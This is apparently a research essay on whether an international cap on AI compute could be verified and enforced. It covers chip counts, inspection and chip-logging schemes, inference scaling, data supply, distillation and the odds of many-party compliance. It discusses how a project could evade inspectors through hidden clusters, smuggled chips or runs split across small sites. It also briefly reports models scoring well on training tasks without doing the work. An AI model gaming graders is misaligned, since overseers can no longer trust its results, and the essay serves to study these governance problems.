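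Others have tried to estimate productivity from how much code Anthropic produces. Its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that this alone would make researchers more than twice as productive, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt calls an earlier claim of a fourfold gain very unlikely. But according to thezvi, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so METR's result was surprisingly high.

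If the formula is roughly right, a cap could slow research a lot without stopping it. Cutting research compute to a tenth, with labour unchanged, would reduce the pace of software progress to a little over a third. A software-only explosion would also be harder. Because labour supplies only 55% of the effect in the formula, the returns to research of 1.2 to 1.9 would shrink to between 0.66 and 1.05, so progress on a fixed stock of chips would accelerate only near the top of that range. These rough figures combine estimates from different sources, and the formula assumes a σ of 1, which nobody has established.

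### Chips to run the AI researchers

A cap on chips would also limit the number of AI researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats the compute for running them as a possible bottleneck in its own right, separate from the compute for experiments and for training. Whitfill and Wu write the total labour supply as

labour = people + (A × inference compute) ÷ c

where c is the compute needed to run one AI researcher. A lab that loses most of its chips therefore loses much of its AI workforce as well as its experiments. This makes the cap stronger than calculations with a fixed amount of labour suggest.

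The largest cluster that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored has 16 H100s, which perform about 4 × 10^15 FLOP per second at a quarter of their peak speed. Running a model with 1 trillion active parameters takes about 2 × 10^12 FLOP per token, so the cluster could produce roughly 2,000 tokens a second. That is enough for 40 agents working at 50 tokens a second each, with no compute left for experiments. A model with a tenth as many active parameters might allow 400 agents, if it were good enough to do the work. By comparison, Anthropic's internal platform had about 30,000 agents in August.

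Better methods would loosen the limit, because A appears in the formula for labour. If better algorithms halve the compute needed to run an AI researcher, the same chips can run twice as many. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds in this way, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation starts from a lab with an enormous number of chips. A hidden group with 40 agents would need methods about 750 times as efficient just to run as many agents as Anthropic did in August.

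## Whether large-scale computing can be found and checked

Limits on chips work only if governments can find the chips and learn what people are doing with them. Rival countries would each want proof that the other was keeping the agreement. Arms control specialists call the process of getting this proof "verification."

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors need to confirm that companies are using their declared chips as they say, and within the rules. They also need to confirm that nobody is doing large amounts of undeclared computing, whether at a known data centre or a hidden one. They have to do both well, because a cheat will look for the weakest check.

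### How much there is to find

By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. About 16 million of these were running, assuming chips take three months to go from sale to use. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives a total of 17.1 million. Nobody has an exact count. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* relies on company accounts, analysts' estimates and news reports, and leaves out smaller manufacturers. Most of its 90% ranges span a factor of about two.

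The numbers for China are even less certain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up legal purchases, smuggled chips, domestic production and chips rented abroad, and got about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk also estimated the total from the computing that Chinese companies seem to need, and got the same number. But this second estimate assumes that only 20% of the country's chips are working at any moment. ChinaTalk also considers 10% and 30% possible, and the total would be about 5.6 million at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%.

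Smuggling is one reason for the uncertainty. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At $30,000 each, $3 billion would buy about 100,000 H100s, or fewer if it also covered the servers that house them. That sum is between the $1 billion worth of chips that Amodei thought a smuggler might hide and the $10 billion worth he thought would be hard to hide. The estimate covers only one route, and Epoch AI published it months after the shipments.

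Large clusters also need a lot of electricity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* uses an illustrative figure of 1,500 watts per H100, which covers the chip and the computing equipment around it. The table applies that figure to three sizes of cluster, with the chips assumed to run at a quarter of their peak speed.

| Cluster | Power | American homes using as much | Time to perform 10^24 FLOP | Time to perform 10^26 FLOP |
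|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 24 kilowatts | 19 | 8 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 1.5 megawatts | 1,200 | 7 weeks | 13 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 150 megawatts | 118,000 | 11 hours | 7 weeks |

World totals give a similar figure. Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* reports Stanford's estimate that AI data centres drew 29.6 gigawatts in late 2025, or about 1,700 watts per H100-equivalent with cooling included. Newer chips need less power for the same amount of computing, so a cluster of a given computing power is getting harder to spot from its electricity use. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's fleet used only about 1,100 watts per H100-equivalent at the end of 2025.

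### The methods and how ready they are

Inspectors could start using some methods almost immediately. Others depend on hardware and software that nobody has finished.

| Method | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers' sales records | How many chips exist and who bought them | Companies have the records, but governments would need to collect and check them |
| Satellite images, permits and power data | Where large sites are | In use |
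| Inspections | Whether chips are where their owners say | Possible now, if the host country agrees |
| Interviews, whistleblowers and spying | Whether anyone knows of a violation | Possible now, but reliability is unclear |
| Security features inside chips | What software a chip has run | On the market, but probably not secure against a government |
| Training records saved by chips | Whether a chip took part in a forbidden run | Research |
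| Network taps and power sensors | Whether a chip's activity matches what its owner declared | Research |

Sales records are the natural starting point because so few companies make the chips. Inspectors could compare what the factories shipped with what data centres declare, then check random samples of chips from manufacture to disposal. Chips sold before the checks began would be harder to trace, though Baker and colleagues think inspectors could still find many of them.

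Satellite images help find and check the largest sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* combines them with building permits, and by September 2026 it covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute at 86 sites. Epoch AI also estimated that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. Intelligence agencies, which aren't limited to public information, can presumably do better. But Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods, because a determined government could hide a site from them.

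### Reading a chip's history

Inspectors who find a data centre still don't know what its chips are doing. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that the chips keep records. At random moments, about once every ten days, each chip would save a copy of the part of the model in its memory. It would then compute a hash of the copy, a short code that practically no other data would produce, and store it where the owner couldn't change it.

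The developer would keep a transcript of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips, check their serial numbers, look for tampering and read the codes stored on them. For each code, the developer would have to produce a transcript that accounts for it. Repeating a whole training run would cost too much, so secured computers would repeat randomly chosen parts and check that the results matched the transcript. The inspectors themselves wouldn't need to see the model or the data.

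Shavit also calculated how many chips inspectors would need to examine. With the values he used, his formula simplifies to

inspections per year ≈ 2.4 × (FLOP all the chips can perform in a year ÷ limit on training FLOP)

The factor of 2.4 gives inspectors a 90% chance of finding at least one chip from a forbidden run within a month of the run's end. It applies to runs that reach at least twice the limit, since a copy saved before a run passes the limit doesn't show a violation. For a limit of 10^25 FLOP and a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit calculated 232,000 chip inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would take about 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

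For the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, the same formula gives about 15 inspectors for a limit of 10^26 FLOP and 1,500 for the limit of 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's draft treaty. Enforcing the draft's reporting rule, which starts at 10^22 FLOP, would take about 150,000 inspectors. So sampling could work well for the main ban but would be impractical for the smaller runs that developers would have to report.

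All this depends on the chips keeping accurate records. Many AI chips already have secure boot, which lets them start only with approved basic software. Some also offer Confidential Computing, which lets two parties run an agreed test on a model without either seeing the other's secrets. Britain's AI Security Institute has used such features in a trial of confidential safety tests with Anthropic. But these products mostly protect customers from ordinary hackers, whereas security features used to verify a treaty would have to withstand a government that owns the chips and can take them apart. Researchers with small budgets have broken the security features of several leading companies. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of these features.

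Engineers can't usually fix a flaw in the hardware after manufacture. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Baker and colleagues therefore also suggest attaching separate devices to existing chips. A network tap would read a sample of the data passing between chips, and sensors would measure power use or temperature. Computers that both countries trusted would then check whether the readings matched the declared work. Each country would want to take the devices apart first, in case the other had built in a way to spy. The strongest taps would require manufacturers to redesign some hardware next to the chips. Sensors are easier to fit but less exact, so a small share of the computing could go unexplained.

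Few people were working on these problems in early 2025. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of devices, and a further $2 million to $10 million expected for related hardware in 2025. One cheaper idea is to let data centres keep serving customers while making it hard for them to train. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers restricting the connections between racks of chips and recomputing a sample of the outputs. It concludes that nobody had yet demonstrated the checks at the level needed, so it remains unclear whether governments could introduce them quickly. *If you can't trust then verify* describes Cankaya's proposal for checking a rival's data centres, and says many parts of the proposal still need extensive work.

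### Inspectors and informants

A secret project also has to keep its staff quiet. OpenAI credited 287 people with contributing to GPT-4, Meta credited 529 for Llama 3, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 for Gemini. Governments could interview such people, protect and reward whistleblowers, and use their intelligence services, all without new technology. Informants could also reveal attempts to tamper with chips or sensors. But nobody knows how reliable these methods would be against a small, loyal and closely watched team, and such a team can do more as AI takes over research. Even a highly automated project would need some people to build and maintain its data centres.

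AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that people could do most of the checking. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading labs, with permission to read internal messages, code and records of computing jobs. AI systems could help them search this material. The essay notes that American and Soviet inspectors once counted warheads by hand at each other's bases.

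This would probably work for declared labs, and it would let governments check much more detailed rules than a limit on FLOP. It would also expose trade secrets to a rival. AI Frontiers argues that governments can already steal most of these secrets. That may be true, but a company that keeps its model architecture secret even from METR is unlikely to welcome Chinese officials. To find hidden labs, the proposal still relies on sales records, satellite images and electricity data.

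### More capability from running a model

As Hooker pointed out, a limit on training compute doesn't count inference. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, uses a rule of thumb in which each tenfold increase in inference compute is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pretraining:

equivalent training FLOP = actual training FLOP × (increase in inference compute)^0.7

By this rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times as much compute for each task performs like a model trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, close to the 10^27 that Ord gives as an example. A model trained within MIRI's limit could then match one trained with far more compute than the limit allows.

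The rule can't hold for every task or every amount of compute. Extra thinking helps most with work such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Many techniques also reach a plateau where more compute adds nothing, though these plateaus have been moving to higher amounts of compute. OpenAI showed its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model, o1-mini.

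The usual count of AI chips, based on peak speed, understates how fast their capacity to run AI agents is growing. From the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, the total peak speed of the world's AI chips grew 2.6-fold. Their capacity to run agents, which also depends on memory and on how fast chips exchange data, grew 4.6-fold, with a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1, according to Epoch AI estimates reported in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). On average, a cluster with a fixed number of H100-equivalents could therefore run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier. Epoch AI expects slower growth from here, and in one test its method overestimated a chip's real output by about a factor of two.

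One reply is that heavy inference needs chips too. Ord notes that if a model takes 100 times as much compute per task, the same data centre can handle only a hundredth as many tasks. Inspectors could therefore notice someone using such a model on a large scale, but they would have much more trouble catching someone who used it for a few important tasks. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews the research on this problem and finds broad support for keeping training thresholds as a first screen and adding rules for inference. It also reports that the engineers designing ways to monitor inference and the people proposing rules for it have so far mostly worked separately.

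Labs also use inference inside training. Reinforcement learning depends on it, and developers can train a new model on the best outputs that an older one produced using a lot of inference compute. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero improved at Go by repeating a cycle like this. Ord thinks the same cycle could lead to very rapid progress in more general systems. The compute is still in the lab, so inspectors can find it, but a company might describe much of it as ordinary use of an existing model. Inspectors would do better to account for all the large-scale computing at a site, as Baker and colleagues propose, than to look only at what the company calls training.

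### Training across several sites

Inspectors could miss a large training run spread over many smaller sites, where satellite images and building inspections would help less. Baker and colleagues say developers are increasingly successful at training this way.

The leading companies still want very large sites. The most computing power at a single site rose from the equivalent of 80,000 H100s in August 2024 to 300,000 in June 2025, according to Epoch AI. But even New Carlisle has less than half the computing power that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, so OpenAI must have divided its work among several sites, though each training run may have stayed at one site.

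Spreading a run across many sites doesn't reduce the number of chips it needs, and slow connections may increase it. The 25,000 H100s that could perform 10^26 FLOP in six months would need more than 1,500 sites if their owner divided them into groups of 16 to stay within MIRI's limit, and many people would know enough to report the run. Sales records would also show that many chips were missing. A run of 10^24 FLOP, however, would need only 16 sites by the same calculation. Spreading out is therefore a much bigger problem for enforcing a low limit than for detecting runs at today's frontier.

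If someone trained a dangerous model on thousands of consumer computers, tracking AI chips would no longer help. Baker and colleagues think informants might still expose such a project, because it would probably involve many people.

### Chips that nobody has counted

Shavit warned in 2023 that owners already had hundreds of thousands of AI chips that governments might be unable to locate or equip with the right security features. Inspectors could not reliably detect a training run small enough for these chips to carry out together. The stock of AI chips has grown greatly since then, and if it kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would pass 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026.

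Most AI computing power would be easy to locate, because five companies own 71% of it, by Epoch AI's estimate, and they have good reason to keep track of their chips. The rest, roughly 6 million H100-equivalents, belongs to others, including smaller cloud companies, governments and buyers of smuggled chips.

Shavit expected older chips to matter less as newer ones got faster. If governments registered every new chip from today and the stock kept growing at its present rate, older chips would make up about 38% of the stock after one year and 15% after two. Their shrinking share helps with monitoring the frontier, since a project with only old chips would fall behind. It helps much less with enforcing a fixed limit, because an old chip can perform as many operations as ever until it wears out. Starting a register early therefore matters more for a ban than for monitoring, and governments could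 do it before they agreed on any limit. The Institute for Progress recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China on AI to prepare verification measures now.

### The smallest run inspectors could catch

If inspectors lost track of 1% of the chips sold by the end of 2025, they would be missing the equivalent of 200,000 H100s. At a quarter of their peak speed, these chips could perform 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, three times the compute used to train Grok 4. A chip count would have to be extraordinarily accurate to rule this out. But running all the missing chips in one place would take about 300 megawatts, and a site that large would be very hard to hide from satellites for long, so satellites could catch what the chip count missed.

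A cluster of 1,000 H100s would be harder to find. It would contain only one in 20,000 of the chips being counted, well within the error of any count, and would use as much power as 1,200 homes. In a year it could perform about 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The sites in Epoch AI's public database are much larger, averaging at least 100,000 H100-equivalents each. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for thousands of chips used for several months, and 2,000 H100s would perform about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in three months. The smallest run that inspectors could detect with much confidence is therefore probably between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, provided that the unfinished technology works.

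That is well below the 10^26 FLOP that some of today's best systems take, so a verified limit on frontier training looks feasible. But the same amount is at or above the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, which would leave inspectors little room for error. The margin is also shrinking. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold to 16-fold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP now will take less than 10^25 within ten months to two years.

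*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that governments could easily detect any dangerous concentration of chips, but this assumes the algorithms of August 2025. At the same yearly rates, by December 2026 the same capability would need between a quarter and a fortieth as many chips. Like Pilz and colleagues, Baker and colleagues doubt that governments could hold back any fixed capability indefinitely, and would use verification mainly to gain time to prepare defences. If people needed more time, governments could also restrict chip production and experiments that use a lot of compute.

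Superintelligence might take far more than 10^26 FLOP, in which case inspectors would have years longer. If it takes only 2 × 10^22, as Byrnes guesses, 1,000 H100s could train it in less than a day, and inspectors probably wouldn't learn of it in time unless someone told them.

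## Whether data is a second bottleneck

A large training run requires data as well as chips. If good data ran short, AI development might slow down even without a treaty, and governments might be able to control data too.

Developers now pretrain on tens of trillions of tokens. DeepSeek used 33 trillion for V4-Pro, its largest 2026 model, according to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). That is more than twice the 14.8 trillion it used for V3 in 2024. According to *CypherTurn* (2026), Z.ai trained GLM-5 on 28.5 trillion. Moonshot trained *Kimi K2* (2025) on 15.5 trillion. The leading American labs generally keep their figures secret.

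### Why compute and data grow together

Until 2022, developers spent most of their extra compute on bigger models. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but each learned from only about 300 billion tokens. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They found that training smaller models on more text would have been a better use of the same compute. To check this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as much text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

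The reason lies in the equation for loss given earlier, where one term shrinks as the number of parameters N grows and another shrinks as the number of tokens D grows. Making only the model bigger leaves the data term where it was. If C is the training FLOP, the lowest loss comes from

N ∝ C^(β ÷ (α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α ÷ (α+β))

Hoffmann and colleagues found that α and β are nearly equal, so both exponents are about a half. A developer with 100 times the compute should therefore use about 10 times the parameters and 10 times the text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that this is also why the best ratio, about 20 tokens per parameter, hardly changes as compute grows. Combined with the rule that training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, it gives

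training tokens ≈ √(20 × FLOP ÷ 6)

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many developers train on more than 20 tokens per parameter to get a model that is cheaper to run. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on almost 700 tokens per active parameter, though this isn't directly comparable because the ratio of 20 comes from models that use all their parameters for every token.

### The stock of public text

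*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) uses the size of Google's index to estimate how much public text people have written. It puts the indexed web at about 510 trillion tokens (95% confidence interval 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion). The paper estimates that 10% to 40% of this text, once duplicates are removed, is good enough for training, but that developers can train on it several times. The result is an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

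| Training run | Text needed at 20 tokens per parameter | Share of 300 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (limit in MIRI's draft treaty) | 1.8 trillion tokens | 0.6% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 18 trillion | 6% |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) | 41 trillion | 14% |
| 5 × 10^28 FLOP | 410 trillion | More than all of it |

Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to use up the stock of public human-written text in about 2028, with an 80% chance of this happening between 2026 and 2032. If developers used five times the ideal number of tokens per parameter, the expected date would move up to 2027.

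V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens are about a ninth of the stock. Datasets have grown about 2.4-fold a year according to Villalobos and colleagues, or 3.7-fold according to a separate Epoch AI count. If they kept growing at those rates from V4-Pro's level in mid-2026, they would use up the stock between early and late 2028. However, DeepSeek's own datasets have grown more slowly, and an American lab may secretly be using a larger one already. Villalobos and colleagues also wrongly predicted in 2022 that high-quality text would run out by 2024. They raised their estimate of the stock after other researchers showed that carefully filtered web pages can be better than hand-picked collections.

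Progress wouldn't stop when the text ran out, because developers could keep making models bigger without adding data. Villalobos and colleagues think this could bring gains equivalent to up to 100 times more compute before leveling off.

A shortage of text would limit the largest training runs first. It would not help enforce a ban at 10^24 FLOP, because a run of that size needs less than a hundredth of the available text. As methods improve and dangerous training runs get smaller, those runs will probably need less text too.

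### Ways to get more data

The easiest way to stretch a dataset is to train on it more than once. Villalobos and colleagues cite experiments by Muennighoff and others in which repetition could make up for a cut of up to 75% in the available text, though each further repetition adds less.

Paying people to write more general text would be far too slow. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. By contrast, OpenAI's models were producing 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or about 36 trillion a year.

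Models trained repeatedly on machine-written text can lose the variety of human writing, a problem known as model collapse. Mixing in human text helps. DeepSeek also filters mass-produced, automatically generated pages out of its web data to reduce the risk of collapse. Synthetic data works best where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics, programming and games.

Reinforcement learning needs a different kind of data. The developer gives a model a task, an environment to work in and a grader that scores the result. An environment might be a copy of a shopping website or a code library with a bug in it. For Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain questioned 18 people who build or use environments, and reported that most tasks cost $200 to $2,000 each. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, but a good copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost around $300,000. Exclusive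 rights multiply the price by four or five. When SemiAnalysis, a research firm, surveyed the market, more than 35 companies had started selling environments.

Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year, according to a September 2025 press report that Barber and Denain cite. At the usual prices, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks. That is still much less than Anthropic spends on compute, which Tom's Hardware estimates at roughly $5.9 billion for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026 alone.

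Money seems to be a smaller obstacle than quality. A model learns nothing from a task it always passes or always fails, so buyers often want the model to succeed at least 2% or 3% of the time at first. Models also find ways to get a high score without doing the work, for example by looking up a later version of the code that already has the bug fix. Builders have to test a grader many times to prevent this. The founder of one company that builds environments told Barber and Denain that finding experts is easier than managing them and checking their work.

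Bad tasks also waste computing power. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that a training run attempts each task 64 times, using 500,000 tokens per attempt. At $15 per million tokens, that is $480 of compute per task, or $2,400 if the lab uses the task in five runs. Mechanize sells training tasks, so it has an interest in persuading labs to pay more for them, and a lab probably pays less than $15 per million tokens to run its own model. Even so, it makes little sense to spend heavily on compute if the tasks are poor.

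This kind of training can clearly improve models a lot without more human text, as OpenAI's progress from GPT-4o to o3 showed. That gain came from tasks, compute and new methods together, so it doesn't show how much the tasks alone contributed. Paid human expertise matters too. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes argues that companies wouldn't spend billions of dollars a year on this expertise if it didn't improve the best models.

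### How much a person learns from

A person who hears and reads 20,000 words a day takes in about 150 million words by the age of 20. Even someone who listened to speech at 150 words a minute for 16 hours a day would reach only about 1 billion. V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens are roughly 26 trillion words, about 180,000 times as many as the first person takes in and 25,000 times as many as the second.

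People also learn from what they see. Villalobos and colleagues count a second of video as about 30 tokens. By that crude measure, 20 years of waking sight come to about 13 billion tokens, still only 1/2,600 of the tokens V4-Pro was trained on.

People become generally intelligent with very little text, so future AI methods might need far less than today's. But some of the difference arises because evolution prepared the brain to learn, and because language models cover more languages and subjects than any person knows.

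The gap is also weaker evidence about the need for chips than about the need for data. At Carlsmith's middle estimate of the brain's computing power, a person performs about 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 20 years, or about 4 × 10^15 for each word they hear or read. DeepSeek used around 4 × 10^11 FLOP per word to pretrain V4-Pro, about 10,000 times less. This comparison is very rough, because much of the brain's computation is for seeing and moving. But people may need so few words partly because they do so much computation for each one. A training method that did the same could need much less data but still require a lot of compute.

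Byrnes expects that the abilities of the brain-like method he has in mind would not depend on training data at all. If he is right, a shortage of text or controls on text would do little to stop that method.

### Data as a means of control

Public text has almost none of the properties that make chips easy to control. Anyone can download Common Crawl, a free archive of more than 250 billion web pages that underlies most open training datasets. At about four bytes per token, the text for a 10^24 FLOP run takes up 7 terabytes, which fits on one hard drive, so inspectors could not expect to find every copy.

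Privately built environments and expert-written data are scarcer. Contracts for environments often cost six or seven figures a quarter, so they leave financial records, and governments could require sellers to report their customers. Labs also need a steady supply of new tasks, because they may drop a task once a model passes it about 70% of the time. Inspectors might learn something about a developer's plans from a sudden order for thousands of AI research tasks.

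This would be a weak barrier, though. An environment is software, so a buyer or thief can copy it as easily as text. Labs increasingly build their own, and capable AI agents can help write them. A secret project would need skilled people or good models to make its tasks, but it wouldn't have to buy anything from a company that inspectors were watching.

That leaves access to the strongest models, which their owners really can withhold as long as nobody steals or publishes them.

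### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, a strong "teacher" model answers questions or works through tasks, and a developer trains a "student" model on the results. The developer avoids the cost of hiring experts and skips many of the experiments needed to find out what works. Labs routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. According to The Decoder, distillation among DeepSeek's own models is central to the later training of V4.

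Distillation can take little data. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes a 2024 project in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University picked about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train an Alibaba model. A model trained this way doesn't gain all the abilities of the model it learns from, and training it still takes chips. In *2028* (2026), Anthropic argues that Chinese labs need a minimum amount of compute to distil effectively, so tighter chip controls would also hinder distillation.

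American labs spent much of 2026 trying to keep competitors from using their models this way. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). By September, Anthropic had linked nearly 200 million exchanges to suspected campaigns and named Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai among those responsible, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

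Distillation is hard to stop because it uses far less text than pretraining, and a lab has to pick out that traffic among the questions of millions of ordinary customers. If an exchange averaged 1,000 tokens, 200 million exchanges would contain 200 billion tokens, less than 1% of V4-Pro's pretraining text.

The US government has backed the labs. The White House published a memo on distillation, and by May a House committee had unanimously approved a bill to address it. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese firms that distil covertly on an industrial scale. Chinese officials told their American counterparts that distillation is a standard technique and that they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but they promised nothing specific.

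The labs' safeguards against distillation seem to be having some effect. People familiar with Z.ai and Moonshot told Reuters (republished in The Business Times) that the safeguards had helped delay Z.ai's next flagship model and had slowed Moonshot's work. But Moonshot began distilling from Google's and Meta's models instead. One lab's safeguards are therefore of limited use unless the other labs have them too, and nobody can block distillation from a model whose parameters are public.

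Sources disagree about how much Chinese labs owe to distillation. In the Reuters article that The Straits Times carried, an American official said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the performance of Kimi K3. Anthropic considers distillation crucial, but the company competes with these labs and wants stricter laws against the practice. The reported delays suggest that distillation matters a good deal, though new American limits on renting chips abroad came at about the same time and may also have contributed to the delays.

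### When the teachers stop improving

The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation leaves a developer dependent on other companies' breakthroughs. That dependence would help a ban on superintelligence. If the leading developers stopped at some level of capability, followers could use the existing models to catch up, but they would have no stronger model to distill to go further.

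Developers could still go further with the cycle Ord describes, training each new model on the best answers the last one produced with a lot of inference compute. A model trained this way can become better than the model that produced the answers in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check them, and these are the skills AI research relies on most.

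## How many parties must agree, and what they stand to lose

If superintelligence takes a huge amount of computing power, few organisations can afford to build it, so fewer parties have to agree to hold back and inspectors have fewer projects to watch. But those organisations have also invested enormous sums in frontier AI and expect a great deal in return.

### Ten companies and two governments

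Five companies could afford to build a cutting-edge model in spring 2026, but according to Second Thoughts, only OpenAI and Anthropic were leading. Google, Meta and xAI were spending as much with weaker results. In September, Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, also saw two American companies dominating the frontier. That could change, since Google has almost as much AI chip capacity as Microsoft and Amazon combined.

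The main Chinese developers are some months behind the American ones. According to Epoch AI, American companies have built every model at the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index puts the best American and Chinese models only 2.7% apart. Both findings can be right, because a small difference in scores can take months to close.

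| Position in late 2026 | Developers | Government |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the pace | Anthropic, OpenAI | United States |
| Able to spend as much | Google, Meta, xAI | United States |
| Months behind | Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai | China |

The list leaves out smaller developers, any secret projects, and everyone who downloads a published model. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026, the best models with public parameters have been only four months behind the best closed ones on average. People who download models matter more to an agreement about today's abilities than to one about superintelligence.

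The Chinese and United States governments already have some power over their own AI companies. China requires developers to register and test their models, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). In the United States, Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls. If each government can bind its own developers, an agreement might need only two parties at first. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, thinks the United States and China would be enough to begin with, and that many other countries would follow.

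### How the odds change with more parties

Suppose each party has a probability p of keeping an agreement for a year, whatever the others do. The chance that all n parties keep it for T years is then

p^(n × T)

| Parties | One year, p = 95% | Ten years, p = 95% | One year, p = 99% | Ten years, p = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 36% | 98% | 82% |
| 10 | 60% | 0.6% | 90% | 37% |
| 50 | 8% | Almost 0 | 61% | 0.7% |

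Ten fairly reliable parties are less likely to keep an agreement for a year than two are. A long agreement is also much harder to keep than a short one. Even two parties that are each 99% reliable each year have only a 55% chance of keeping a deal for 30 years, and MIRI researchers think a halt might need to last for decades.

In practice, the parties don't act independently. Five American companies under one law pose something closer to one risk than five, and good inspections make every party more likely to comply. A breach by a party with few chips might not matter much. But a government's position can change when its leader does, and President Trump has two years left in office.

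As the computing power needed to build superintelligence falls, more parties will have enough chips to build it, even if nobody buys more. An agreement that only two governments need to keep today might therefore have to include many more in a few years.

### Why companies want to slow down together

Even a small number of labs may not cooperate. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs to players in a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone might be safer if all the labs slowed down, but a lab that slows down alone loses ground to the rest. So each lab has a reason to keep going, whatever it expects the others to do.

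More than 1,200 employees of the leading labs described this pressure in "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published on 28 July 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signers included Amodei, Kaplan, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

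Support for the letter varied a lot between companies. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reports that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. xAI was notably absent, which matters because one well-funded developer outside an agreement could make the others unwilling to stay in it. Nate Soares thought the letter was too soft, since better security and oversight would do little to control a self-improving superintelligence.

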